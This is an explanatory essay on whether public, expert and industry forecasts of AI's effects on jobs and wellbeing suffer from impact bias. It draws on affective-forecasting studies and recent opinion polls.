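# Do forecasts of AI's effects on wellbeing suffer from impact bias?

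## What is impact bias, and what would show it in a forecast about AI?

Impact bias is the tendency to overestimate how strongly a future event will change the way people feel, or how long the change will last. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, list studies that found it in sports fans, dieters, students, and people waiting for the result of an HIV test. Forecasts about artificial intelligence are worth checking for it because many people expect AI to cause lasting misery by eliminating jobs or lasting happiness by creating wealth. Nobody appears to have compared a long-run forecast of this kind with how people later felt, and for most of these forecasts it is too early to do so. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, so we need to distinguish impact bias from what merely looks like it.

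Two forecasts from the autumn of 2026 are typical of many others. In *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, Hills (2026) assumes the optimists are right about the economics, so that productivity soars, everyone shares the gains, and nobody who loses a job to AI goes hungry. But Hills predicts that for people who built their lives around their work, losing it "will still be an identity crisis". Elon Musk is much more optimistic. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance* that, after a White House summit on AI in September, Musk called an "age of abundance" the most likely outcome, with a universal high income and better healthcare.

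Either forecast would show impact bias only if the jobs disappeared, or the money arrived, much as predicted, and people then felt less changed by it than the forecaster expected, or changed for a shorter time. If a forecast failed because AI left most jobs unaffected, or because the money never reached ordinary households, the mistake would be about technology or politics.

### Life satisfaction, daily feelings and purpose

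"Feel" can refer to at least three things that researchers measure. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Daily feelings are the emotions people have from moment to moment. In guidelines for national statistics offices, the OECD (2025) recommends asking about a period of 24 hours or less, because memory distorts anything longer, and asking about good and bad feelings separately, because a person can have plenty of both in one day. A sense of purpose, which the OECD treats as part of "eudaimonia", is the feeling that what one does is worthwhile and meaningful.

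Measures of wellbeing can diverge because they respond to different things. People judge their life as a whole against some standard of what it ought to be, while their daily feelings depend more on what they are doing at the time. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), in *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review of research on people without jobs, give unemployment as the clearest case. It lowers life satisfaction, yet some studies find that the daily feelings of people with and without jobs are about the same on average. Many people do not much enjoy working, and unemployed people have more time for things they do enjoy. Retirees often report high life satisfaction, but meta-analyses find a small loss of purpose after retirement. People who leave exhausting jobs with little autonomy, however, often gain a sense of purpose.

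A prediction that AI will make people miserable could be right about life satisfaction but wrong about daily feelings. Hills's "identity crisis" mostly concerns purpose and how people judge their own lives. A survey of only how sad people felt yesterday might miss it.

### The bias and its causes

An affective forecast is a prediction of how a future event will make someone feel. For example, a buyer might expect a new car to brighten every drive to work. People usually predict correctly whether an event will feel good or bad, but misjudge how good or bad it will feel.

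The amount has two parts, intensity and duration. *Time heals all wounds* uses the example of a long relationship ending unexpectedly. Intensity is how bad you will feel, and duration is how long you will feel that bad. Someone who expects a year of despair and gets two months of ordinary sadness has overestimated both. Overestimating the duration is called durability bias.

Errors in predicting how intense a feeling will be are hard to tell apart in data from errors in predicting how long it will last. If people are less unhappy two months after a break-up than they predicted, they may never have been as unhappy as they expected, or they may have been that unhappy at first and recovered faster. A single measurement can't show which happened, which is why Wilson and Gilbert replaced "durability bias" as the general term with the broader "impact bias". Levine, Lench, Kaplan and Safer argued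 in 2012 that people may well overestimate duration but overestimate initial intensity much less than the literature had suggested. *The impact bias is alive and well (2013)* disputed their handling of the evidence. For AI, duration matters most, since the claim at issue is that the misery or happiness will last.

Focalism, one cause of impact bias, is concentrating on one future event and neglecting everything else that will shape how one feels. *Using emotion to guide decisions* gives the example of people planning a beach holiday who picture the sunset but not the sunburn or the wet, sandy clothes.

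A second cause, immune neglect, is the failure to foresee how much coping and reinterpretation will reduce the distress caused by a bad event. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) proposed in *Immune Neglect* that people have a "psychological immune system" and are mostly unaware of it. After a break-up, for example, people gradually come to see their former partner as less suitable. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) suggest in *Affective Forecasting* that people don't anticipate this change because it happens without a conscious decision.

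Adaptation happens when an event's effect on wellbeing fades while the new circumstances persist. A student who gets an unexpected A is overjoyed, then finds reasons for the grade and thinks about it less and less, even though the A is still on the transcript. A laid-off worker who feels well again after finding another job has not adapted to unemployment, because the unemployment is over. A forecaster could fail to predict this recovery because they didn't foresee the new job, without misjudging how unemployment feels. Some people do not return to their old level of wellbeing even after finding work, an after-effect that researchers call scarring.

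Focalism and the failure to anticipate ordinary adaptation can inflate expectations of both good and bad events, but immune neglect applies mainly to bad ones, which people have a motive to explain away. Other things equal, we would therefore expect forecasts of ruin to be more exaggerated than forecasts of bliss. That is a guess from the mechanisms, and nobody has measured it for AI.

### Wrong about the job, or wrong about the feeling

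A forecast about AI and wellbeing usually combines three claims: that an event will happen, that certain circumstances will follow, and that people in those circumstances will feel a certain way. An error in any of them can make the final prediction wrong, but only an error about how people will feel can be impact bias.

Wilson and Gilbert use the example of a dog to distinguish impact bias from imagining the wrong event. A prospective owner pictures a companion who fetches the newspaper, but gets one who chews shoes and needs a walk in freezing rain at six in the morning. The owner is disappointed, but may have been right about how much joy the imagined dog would have brought. Impact bias, in their account, is the error people make "even when they know what the future event is likely to entail".

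Much of the public dispute over AI, including the serious doubts below, concerns events and circumstances rather than feelings. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic on what governments should do *if* displacement turns out to be large and permanently lowers the demand for labour. In *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the investor Vinod Khosla accepts that money may not matter by 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare* (Puri, 2026) notes that the transition and the fair sharing of the gains remain uncertain.

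Musk's abundance forecast also predicts circumstances, in this case incomes and hospitals, rather than feelings. Listeners readily add the happiness themselves. Wilson and Gilbert observe that many questions about future events are proxies for questions about future feelings. People want to know whether they will be rich, for example, because they assume they know how being rich will make them feel. Any impact bias in the forecast would lie in that unstated assumption.

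Hills's forecast is a clearer example because it assumes people's finances stay the same and predicts only a psychological effect. But it gives no figure for how long the identity crisis would last, and the term could cover six bad months or twenty bad years. Hills cites a Swedish study in which retirees whose self-esteem had depended on success at work were more prone to depressive symptoms, and a Chinese one in which former leaders of state work units were more depressed than their peers. As Hills reports them, both studies compare some retirees with others, which helps identify who suffers most but not how long the suffering lasts.

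The errors are easy to confuse, as an invented example shows. Ana, a translator, rates her life at 7 out of 10. She predicts that she will lose her job to AI next year, be out of work for five years, and rate her life at 4 that whole time. Here are four ways it might turn out.

| What happens to Ana | One year after the expected loss | Five years after | What she got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the job, finds an equally good one after 18 months | 4 | 7 | Circumstances |
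| Loses the job, stays out of work | 4 | 6 | Feelings (their duration) |
| Keeps the job | 7 | 7 | The event; her forecast of feelings goes untested |
| Loses the job, finds another after 18 months, never feels right again | 4 | 4 | Circumstances, though her number is correct |

A researcher who looked only at the five-year column would find that Ana was too gloomy by three points in the first row and by two in the second. The three-point error involves no impact bias, because her judgement of how unemployment would feel was accurate for as long as she was unemployed. The two-point error is impact bias, because she was right about the labour market but wrong about how she would feel. Her prediction in the last row matches the outcome only by accident, since she foresaw neither the new job nor that it would fail to help.

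The same goes for windfalls. Suppose Ana expects an AI dividend to lift her from 7 to 9 permanently. If the dividend never comes, we can't tell how well she predicts her feelings. She has overestimated its effect if she receives it, is at 8 for a year and then returns to 7.

### What a proper test needs

First, before the event, somebody has to record a forecast of how large its effect will be and how long it will last. The forecast should isolate the effect of that event. People asked how satisfied they will be in five years also take into account everything else they expect, such as children, illness or a move, so it is more useful to ask both how satisfied they would be if they lost their job and how satisfied they would be if they kept it.

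Then the event has to happen, in roughly the circumstances the forecaster had in mind, and someone has to measure wellbeing afterwards on the same scale and with the same question. The wording matters because *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that people forecast their feelings *about* an event more accurately than their feelings "in general". If researchers asked workers how bad they would feel about being replaced, and later asked how happy they were these days, the change of question could create a gap between the forecast and the outcome.

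A test for impact bias requires ratings taken at the time, because people can misremember how good their lives were. *Affective forecasting* (Coleman, 2022), a review for the Happier Lives Institute, describes kidney patients who expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, but it rose by about 15. Afterwards, the patients remembered their earlier lives as worse than they had rated them before the operation. Relying on those memories would have overstated the benefit and made the patients' forecasts look more accurate than they were.

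The last requirement is a comparison with people whom the event spared, because wellbeing drifts for other reasons. Let $D_t$ be the average life satisfaction of displaced workers $t$ years after the loss, and $S_t$ that of similar workers who kept their jobs, with $t = 0$ just before it. The effect of displacement is then

$$E_t = (D_t - D_0) - (S_t - S_0).$$

If displaced workers' wellbeing falls from 7.0 to 6.2 while that of the other workers falls from 7.0 to 6.7 because the year was bad for everyone, the effect of displacement is −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5. Workers who had forecast an effect of −1.5 overestimated it by 1 point. Repeating the calculation for several values of $t$ distinguishes errors about intensity from errors about duration. Too large a forecast in the first months suggests an error about intensity, while a forecast that stays low as $E_t$ rises back towards zero shows durability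 bias. The estimate depends on how well the groups match, since the wellbeing of people who lose their jobs may already have been changing differently.

A study of college housing, which Wilson and Gilbert summarise, comes close to the ideal. Students predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how happy they would be a year after a lottery assigned them to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the dormitory to make a large difference, but a year later the two groups were almost equally happy. The lottery made the groups comparable, and students used the same scale to predict and to report their happiness. Because the study followed up only once, it cannot show whether the students in the undesirable dormitories were ever as unhappy as they had feared. Other well-known studies, of football fans the day after a game and of professors years after being refused tenure, meet the conditions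 to varying degrees. For job loss, a German panel study of people's forecasts of their own satisfaction comes closest.

### Forecasts about other people, and about everyone

Nearly all of this research concerns people predicting their own feelings. Hills is predicting other people's feelings, as is anyone who hears Musk promise high incomes and concludes that the public will be happy. Statisticians distrust people's reports of others' wellbeing even in the present, and the OECD guidelines don't allow one member of a household to report another's.

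There are reasons to expect larger errors in forecasts about other people. Coleman explains that people asked how happy a blind person is tend to imagine *becoming* blind, so they judge years of living with the condition by the initial shock. They also know less about other people's ability to cope than about their own, so immune neglect is stronger in forecasts about others, especially those unlike the forecaster. Labels can make these errors larger. In one experiment that Coleman cites, people who knew which team a fan supported predicted about twice as much unhappiness after a defeat as people who did not. "Worker displaced by AI" is a similar label, so it may also lead forecasters to predict more unhappiness.

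However, part of the error may be ignorance. People who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics spend 32% of their time in a good mood. Among people who had a paraplegic friend or relative, the guess was 53%. The difference seems to come more from not knowing what the life involves, which in Ana's terms is a mistake about circumstances, than from a quirk of emotional prediction. An executive who forecasts despair among laid-off call-centre staff could be mistaken about their circumstances, their emotional response, or both.

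Distance in time also distorts forecasts. In a study that Wilson and Gilbert describe, people imagining a good day tomorrow included some annoyances, such as a chemistry test, while people imagining a good day a year from now left them out. Forecasts of life in 2040 presumably leave out even more. But Coleman cites experiments in which people were more likely to underestimate their future feelings when an event seemed remote and unimportant, so we can't assume that every long-range forecast about AI exaggerates its effects on wellbeing.

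Unlike a personal forecast, a forecast about a whole society must also account for how many people are affected. If one person in ten loses a full point of life satisfaction and nobody else changes, the national average falls by a tenth of a point. A commentator may therefore predict those people's losses correctly and still be wrong to conclude that the country will be miserable.

While AI displaces translators and leaves plumbers alone, researchers can compare the two. If it transforms most work, few unaffected workers will be left to compare. The meaning of being out of work may also change. Chan and colleagues expect the norm that adults should have jobs to persist in the short term, and to keep hurting people without work wherever displacement is uneven, but they think large shifts in working patterns could eventually change the norm. Unemployed people today rate their lives in a society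 where most of their neighbours have jobs, so their ratings are weaker evidence about a society where most people don't.

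## What do the public and experts predict AI will do to wellbeing?

Most Americans expect AI to make life less meaningful. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center polled 1,505 US adults in May 2026, and 64% agreed that by replacing people in most tasks, "AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life" (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). The other 36% agreed instead that by freeing people from most routine tasks, AI will let them find greater purpose and meaning.

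The two statements describe different circumstances as well as different feelings. In one, AI replaces people in most tasks, while in the other it relieves them of most *routine* tasks. Someone who expects AI to take over only the dull parts of work has good reason to choose the cheerful statement, whatever they think about human psychology.

The 64–36 split also probably makes opinion look firmer than it is, because the question had no middle option. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) included one when it surveyed 1,005 US adults in July 2025. Asked a general question about changes for better or worse, 41% expected both in fairly equal measure, 20% did not know and 5% expected little or no change, so only about a third chose better or worse.

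The 2025 survey also comes closest to a dated forecast of wellbeing. Respondents judged how life with AI in 2035 would affect a list of human capacities, compared with life before advanced AI tools. For mental wellbeing, 42% expected more negative change than positive and 12% expected the reverse. On a separate question about the size of AI's impact on human capacities as a whole, 52% expected it to be revolutionary or "deep and meaningful", 38% clear and distinct, and 10% barely perceptible or inconsequential (Rainie, *Public views on being human in 2035*, 2025).

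*The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, October 2026) does more to separate circumstances from feelings. In this survey of US adults, 65% agreed that people would lose purpose and dignity if AI took some of the meaning out of work. Because the question is conditional, people can answer it even if they doubt that AI will make work less meaningful. But the condition nearly implies the answer, since it would be odd if work lost its meaning and nobody's sense of purpose suffered. Among workers, 70% called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose. That is a good reason to expect some loss, but it doesn't show how long they would miss the work.

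The same survey also asked about workers' chances of flourishing and leading a meaningful life in five years' time. AI would improve those chances according to 26% of adults and reduce them according to 34%, a much narrower gap than in May. A third of recent chatbot users answered "both equally".

### Fewer jobs, better days

Americans are more confident about AI's effect on employment. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in a June survey of 3,488 adults, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer U.S. jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more.

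Much of the world agrees, though less strongly. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes pessimism about jobs and inequality in a Pew survey of 37 countries. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that a median of 46% across those countries expected fewer jobs over 20 years, 9% expected more, 13% expected not much difference and 25% were unsure. More people expected losses than gains in 34 of the 37 countries.

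Less than a week later, Gallup published seemingly opposite results, also from 37 countries. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of them, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. In 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI thought it would improve their daily lives. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, adds that worry is high in Western countries.

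Both polls can be right, since a shopkeeper might expect AI to save an hour of paperwork a day and also to eliminate jobs across the country. But the contrast shows the risk of treating a forecast about employment as a forecast of unhappiness. Pew's question about jobs doesn't cover whether the people without them will be poor, bored or comfortably retired.

*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports similarly mixed results from an online poll of more than 7,300 US adults, which Axios and the polling company CivicScience ran in October 2026. The poll's index has six components, including AI's effects on quality of life, society, jobs and economic growth. Only growth had more positive answers than negative ones, by 10 points. On job creation, negative answers led by about 30 points. So Americans expect at least part of what Musk promises, a richer economy, but not a better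 quality of life from it.

Other polls measure how people feel about AI now, not how they expect to feel. In Pew's June survey, 52% said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents marked which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Job loss came first, at 64%, but that figure includes everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". It's also unclear from the answers how much people worry because losing a job would be terrible, because it seems likely, or because the first few months would be hard.

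Anthropic used a different format to ask about hopes, having people choose their top three from a list of 17, so we can't compare the two results to tell whether hope or fear is stronger. Curing diseases was among the top three for 48% of people. Therapy and relief from loneliness were among the least popular choices.

### Oneself and everyone else

People tend to be more hopeful about their own lives than about everyone else's. In Gallup's survey, majorities in 25 countries expected AI to improve their own daily lives, but majorities in only 18 expected it to be good for their country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on the field, summarises a 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Respondents in North America and Europe were also more hopeful about AI's effect on their own jobs than on the job market. Across all 30 countries, 56% thought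 it unlikely that AI would replace their current job within five years, and only 11% thought it very likely.

These answers can be consistent. If AI eliminated one job in ten, a country would have far fewer jobs, but most workers would still be right to expect to keep theirs. In Elon University's October survey, half of workers were highly confident of adapting their skills to their current job, while 52% of all adults thought AI would leave most workers with little control over their futures. Perhaps only half of workers will adapt.

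The gap is larger when people report their own feelings. Rainie and Anderson's May poll asked the 1,163 chatbot users in its sample how often they felt various emotions when they thought about AI. Of these, 45% felt curious always or very often and 28% felt optimistic, compared with 13% who felt anxious, 7% obsolete and 5% useless. AI had improved motivation to learn new skills for 52% of them and worsened it for 5%. Yet most adults in the same poll expected AI to undermine "our" sense of purpose, and 46% were not confident that people would keep their motivation and purpose as AI advances.

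These users were describing the AI of spring 2026, while the purpose question asked about a future in which AI does most tasks, so they may expect it to get worse. The comparison also leaves out anyone too upset by AI to use it. It therefore doesn't establish that people know AI is fine for them and exaggerate what it does to others. Still, the gloomiest forecasts here are about people in general, and for the reasons given earlier, we would expect ignorance of how others live and cope to distort those forecasts most.

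### What AI experts expect

AI experts are much more optimistic than the public about AI's effects on work, the economy and medical care. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based experts who had written or presented work at AI-related conferences. In the surveys, conducted in the second half of 2024, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. The gap was similar for the economy (69% and 21%) and somewhat narrower for medical care (84% and 44%). Few in either group expected a positive effect on personal relationships (22% and 7%). More experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (39%) than to increase it (19%).

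The optimism disappears when the question is about mental wellbeing. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human in the AI Age* (2025) describes answers from more than 300 technology experts around the world. They expected mostly negative change by 2035 in nine of twelve human traits, including mental wellbeing and the sense of identity and purpose. A graphic from the Imagining the Digital Future Center gives the split for mental wellbeing: 45% expected more negative change than positive, 14% more positive than negative, and 28% a fairly equal mixture. The public's figures three months later were almost the same, 42% and 12%. (The text of the AI Index puts the negative shares at 53% for experts and 55% for the public, but these don't match its own chart, which agrees with Elon's figures.)

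AI experts expect better circumstances than the public does, but it isn't clear that they expect people to feel better. The two groups of experts are different, however, and those who reply to a survey about "being human" may be unusually worried about the subject. Expertise in AI also doesn't give anyone special knowledge of how people respond to unemployment or wealth.

The Elon centre consulted technologists, policymakers and scholars again for an April 2026 report on human resilience. In Rainie and Anderson's summary, these experts stressed that institutions must change quickly for people to keep control over their lives. This is advice rather than a forecast of how people will feel.

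Anthropic's employees expect far more change from AI than US adults do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked both groups mostly the same questions. Over half the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could do four-fifths or more of the work they do now. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that the researchers surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August. They also used a model to calculate the economic growth that each person's answers implied, according to the summary. The median for 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

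In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues' comparison therefore suggests that the groups disagree mostly about what AI will be able to do. The staff's forecast of 17% growth a year would mean abundance by any standard, but it covers only their circumstances, so we can't tell whether they expect to enjoy life in 2030.

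### What the heads of AI companies promise

Heads of AI laboratories have published optimistic essays that discuss feelings more than most surveys do. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts that AI will help to cure most mental illness and could also improve ordinary people's everyday experience. He argues that most meaning comes from relationships rather than paid work, and that an activity doesn't become pointless because an AI can do it better. On this view, people who lose their work to AI would not lose much meaning, which is a claim about the intensity of the initial loss rather than about how well people would adapt to it.

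Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, does account for adaptation. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he describes people getting used to each new AI capability and soon demanding the next. He applies this idea to amazement at technology but does not discuss what it implies for happiness. He predicts that people's expectations will rise, but that capabilities will rise just as fast. If satisfaction depends on the gap between what people have and what they expect, people would then have more but be about as satisfied as before. His account of adaptation therefore gives some reason to doubt that AI will make people lastingly happier, though a reader could come away from the essay expecting that it will.

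Altman also expects people to keep loving their families and swimming in lakes through the 2030s. His is one of the few forecasts in this literature to acknowledge that most of life will not be about AI.

### Direction, size and duration

A forecast can have impact bias only if it specifies how strongly or for how long people's feelings will change. The table classifies the forecasts above on that basis. "Direction" means better or worse, or more or fewer.

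| Forecast | Direction | Size | Duration | About whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainie and Anderson: purpose and meaning | Yes | No | No | People in general |
| Rainie and Anderson: bonds between people | Yes | Roughly | No | People in general |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center: flourishing in five years | Yes | No | No | Workers in general |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center: mental wellbeing by 2035 (public) | Yes | Only for all capacities together | No | People in general |
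| Elon University: the same (experts) | Yes | Only for all traits together | No | People in general |
| Lippert: jobs over 20 years | Yes, for jobs | No | No | The country |
| Chalfant, on Gallup: daily life | Yes | No | No | Oneself |
| Chalfant, on Gallup: effect on the country | Yes | No | No | The country |
| Berkowitz: quality of life | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic: possible harms | Worry now | Strength of the worry | No | Oneself |
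| Pew Research Center: experts and public | Yes | No | No | Society |
| Sacher and colleagues: own work by 2030 | Yes, for AI's abilities | Share of work | No | Oneself |
| Amodei's essay | Yes | Large for mental illness | No | Everyone |
| Altman's essay | Yes | No | In part: novelty fades | Everyone |

In the May poll, 33% said AI would weaken bonds between people "a lot" and 36% said "somewhat". These answers come closest to predicting both the direction and the size of an effect. But nobody can say how large a drop in a later survey would count as "a lot", so even this forecast could hardly be shown to be exaggerated.

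Most of these polls ask only whether AI will make life better or worse, so the answers can't be wrong about the size or duration of the effect. If everyone predicted that AI would make people's lives worse, they would be right whether average life satisfaction fell by a tenth of a point for six months or by two points permanently. As we saw, people usually predict correctly whether they will feel good or bad, so these polls cover the part of emotional forecasting where we would expect the fewest errors.

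A percentage of respondents also says nothing about the average amount of change they expect. Imagine that the 64% who expect AI to undermine purpose each foresee a loss of 0.2 points of life satisfaction, while the 36% who expect more purpose each foresee a gain of 1 point. The average forecast is then

$$0.64 \times (-0.2) + 0.36 \times 1 \approx +0.23.$$

A clear majority would be pessimistic, but the average forecast would be an improvement. These sizes are invented, and the real ones could just as well make the average much more pessimistic than the headline result.

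The 2025 survey for 2035 has one question about the direction of change and another about its size, but the question about size covers human capacities as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much respondents expect wellbeing to change. A respondent could expect a large change in how people learn and only a slight dip in their mood. Combining the two headline results, "mostly negative" and "deep", would produce a forecast of deep unhappiness that few of the respondents may have intended. In response to a similar Ipsos question, 67% agreed that AI products would "profoundly change" their daily lives within three to five years, but they could have been hoping for that change.

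Phrases such as "by 2035", "five years from now" and "over the next 20 years" indicate when an effect should be visible but not how long it should last, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who thinks AI will make it harder to flourish in 2031 may be picturing a temporary decline while the labour market adjusts, or a permanent one. A pollster could distinguish these views by asking the same people about 2031 and 2041. It would be better still to ask the pair of questions suggested earlier, about life with and without the job, for both one year and five years after the loss. The wording of such questions might inflate the answers by focusing attention on AI, but the answers would provide numbers that researchers could check.

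The lack of numbers makes it hard to tell whether the public's forecasts about AI suffer from impact bias. The polls show that many people expect a change for the worse, particularly for others. Journalists and politicians can easily turn this into a forecast of lasting misery, which the respondents never made.

### Has anyone tested a forecast about AI?

Academic research on AI has hardly addressed subjective wellbeing, meaning how people themselves feel and rate their lives. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) found this in a review of 768 studies of AI and wellbeing, defined broadly to include health, income and employment. Of these studies, 54% were conceptual and only 28% were quantitative. AI was presented as harmful in 46% and as beneficial in 44%.

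The studies of subjective wellbeing were slightly more often positive (46%) than negative (41%). Luna Carmeno and colleagues think this is probably because many of these studies test tools designed to make people feel better, such as emotional support apps. Their main search ended with publications from 2024, so it misses most recent work. But even a new study of such an app would be weak evidence of how people feel years after AI has taken over their occupation.

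In Anthropic's survey, 56% of respondents worried about people becoming unable to think without AI. To check this fear against something more concrete, Anthropic then asked respondents how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Only about a fifth of the worried group expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who were not worried. Anthropic concludes that the fear is mostly "anticipatory", meaning people fear dependency before experiencing it.

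That doesn't show that the fear is exaggerated. People who use AI every day at work worry less about dependency than people who never do, and they would presumably lose more if it disappeared, which could explain the odd pattern. Someone who avoids AI because they fear relying on it will also truthfully say they could manage without it. The answers about disruption are also untested forecasts, because nobody switched the AI off.

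The closest thing to a direct test is a study of AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. Stanford HAI cites De Freitas and colleagues (2024) as finding that AI companions can reduce loneliness about as much as interacting with another person does. Their study also found that people underestimated how much companions would relieve loneliness.

This is the reverse of impact bias, though it may be less surprising than it looks because a conversation with a chatbot is a minor event. People who have never had one of this kind may also imagine something clumsier than they get, so part of their error may be about the chatbot rather than their own feelings. The relief came over days rather than years, so the result isn't evidence about durability bias. It is evidence against assuming that people exaggerate every emotional effect of AI, and it is consistent with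 loneliness ranking low among the hopes in Anthropic's survey.

AI companions could affect wellbeing more in future. In forecasts summarised by Stanford HAI, the median expert expected 30% of US adults to use one daily by 2040, while the median member of the public expected 20%. Researchers don't yet know whether these relationships reduce loneliness in the long term or eventually leave people more isolated.

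## Do people really overestimate how long events will affect them?

People tend to overestimate how much a bad event will lower their general happiness days, weeks or months later. They are much better at predicting how they will feel when they think about the event. Psychologists took more than a decade to separate these two findings. The difference matters for forecasts about AI because someone could stay bitter for life about losing a career to it and still enjoy most of their days.

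### Break-ups, tenure and a lost election

Gilbert and colleagues first studied events from ordinary life. They asked some people to predict how happy they would be in general at a certain time after an event, and asked people who had been through it how happy they were. Everyone answered on a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

The figures on relationships come from 532 students at the University of Texas at Austin. Those on careers come from current and former assistant professors there who had either won tenure (a permanent post) or failed to get it. For the 1994 election for governor of Texas, the researchers stopped 57 voters outside a polling station and reached 25 of them by phone a month later.

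| Event | Time since the event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness | People reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up | Up to 2 months | 3.89 | 5.42 | 36 |
| New relationship | Up to 6 months | 5.79 | 5.91 | 57 |
| Tenure refused | 1–5 years | 3.42 | 4.71 | 7 |
| Tenure refused | 6–10 years | 4.97 | 5.23 | 13 |
| Tenure granted | 1–5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 | 25 |
| Tenure granted | 6–10 years | 5.65 | 5.82 | 22 |
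| Preferred candidate lost | 1 month | 4.07 | 5.33 | 15 |
| Preferred candidate won | 1 month | 4.90 | 4.40 | 10 |

(The paper's text gives 10 losers and 15 winners, the reverse of its table.)

Students who had never been through a break-up rated their happiness at 5.27 and expected a break-up to lower it to 3.89. Those who had recently been through one were just as happy as those who never had. But the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, students who take rejection badly may cling to their partners or avoid having any, and some of those with a recent break-up may have wanted it. The election study avoids these problems, since the same voters made the predictions and reported the results, and none of them could choose the outcome. Supporters of the losing candidate, Ann Richards, expected to be almost a point less happy than before, but they ended up slightly happier.

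The tenure study is the closest to a forecast about AI and work, but its evidence is thin. Only seven respondents had been denied tenure in the previous five years. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) later summarised the study as showing that professors overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure, but the decisions in the "1–5 years" group were on average only 2.6 years old. Gilbert and colleagues also didn't separate people who had found a good post elsewhere from those who hadn't, so some of the group's happiness may have come from changed circumstances.

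The professors' longer-range forecasts were accurate. They expected the gap in happiness between winning and losing tenure to shrink from about 2.5 points in the first five years to 0.7 in the next five. The actual gaps were 0.5 and 0.6, and neither differed reliably from zero in such a small sample. So the professors knew they would get over a refusal, but thought it would take longer than it did. If people think about AI in the same way, they will overestimate their misery in the first few years more than in the tenth.

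Across the three studies, the overestimate was substantial for bad events (about 0.4, measured as a correlation) and close to zero for good ones (0.12 at most). That fits the earlier guess that forecasts of disaster would be more exaggerated than forecasts of great happiness. Gilbert and colleagues suspected that immune neglect caused the difference, but they also pointed out that the bad events may simply have been more extreme than the good ones.

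### Coping that people don't foresee

The election study contains a hint of immune neglect. Before the vote, Richards's supporters rated how good a governor George W. Bush would be at 2.9 out of 7, and they expected to think the same a month after he won. By then they rated him at 3.6, although he had not yet taken office and so had done nothing as governor to change their opinion.

For a stricter test, Gilbert and colleagues staged a job rejection. They told 91 women students that they could earn $25 by trying out products, but would first have to read answers to interview questions into a microphone while business students listened in the next room. Half believed that one business student would decide, using questions with little relevance to the job. The other half believed that three would decide, using relevant questions, and would reject an applicant only if all three independently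 thought her unsuitable. Every applicant then received a rejection letter, which was much easier to dismiss if it came from one badly informed student than if three had agreed on it.

The applicants did not foresee that the fairness of the decision would matter. On a ten-point scale, they expected their happiness to fall by about 2 points under either procedure, both immediately and ten minutes later. It actually fell by only 0.4 to 0.7 points at first. Ten minutes later, those given the unfair decision were back at their starting level, while those given the fair one were 1.3 points below theirs. The difference after ten minutes was statistically significant, but the result of a test of the whole pattern of forecasts and feelings over time was not.

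Much of the error was there from the first moment, before anyone had had long to rationalise, so people misjudged how strongly they would feel as well as how long the feeling would last. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook their own coping, but it covers only ten minutes, so it can't show how much they will overlook when the coping takes years.

It is unclear whether losing a job to AI would be easy to explain away. Translators whose whole department is replaced haven't been judged individually, but if they have watched the software do better work than theirs, their situation is closer to the unanimous verdict.

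### What football fans leave out

In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) tested the other main cause, which is that people neglect everything else that will be going on. They asked 88 football fans at two Virginia universities to predict their happiness after a game between their teams and on each of the next seven days. Before predicting, about half the fans filled in a "diary" for a day shortly after the game. These fans estimated how many hours they would spend on ten activities, such as classes, meals and seeing friends, and wrote down what they expected to be doing each hour.

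Fans who had filled in the diary predicted that the result would affect them less over the next three days than other fans did, though not on the day itself. They also expected to think about the game less. The other fans' predictions levelled off by the fourth day, so even they did not expect to grieve or celebrate for long.

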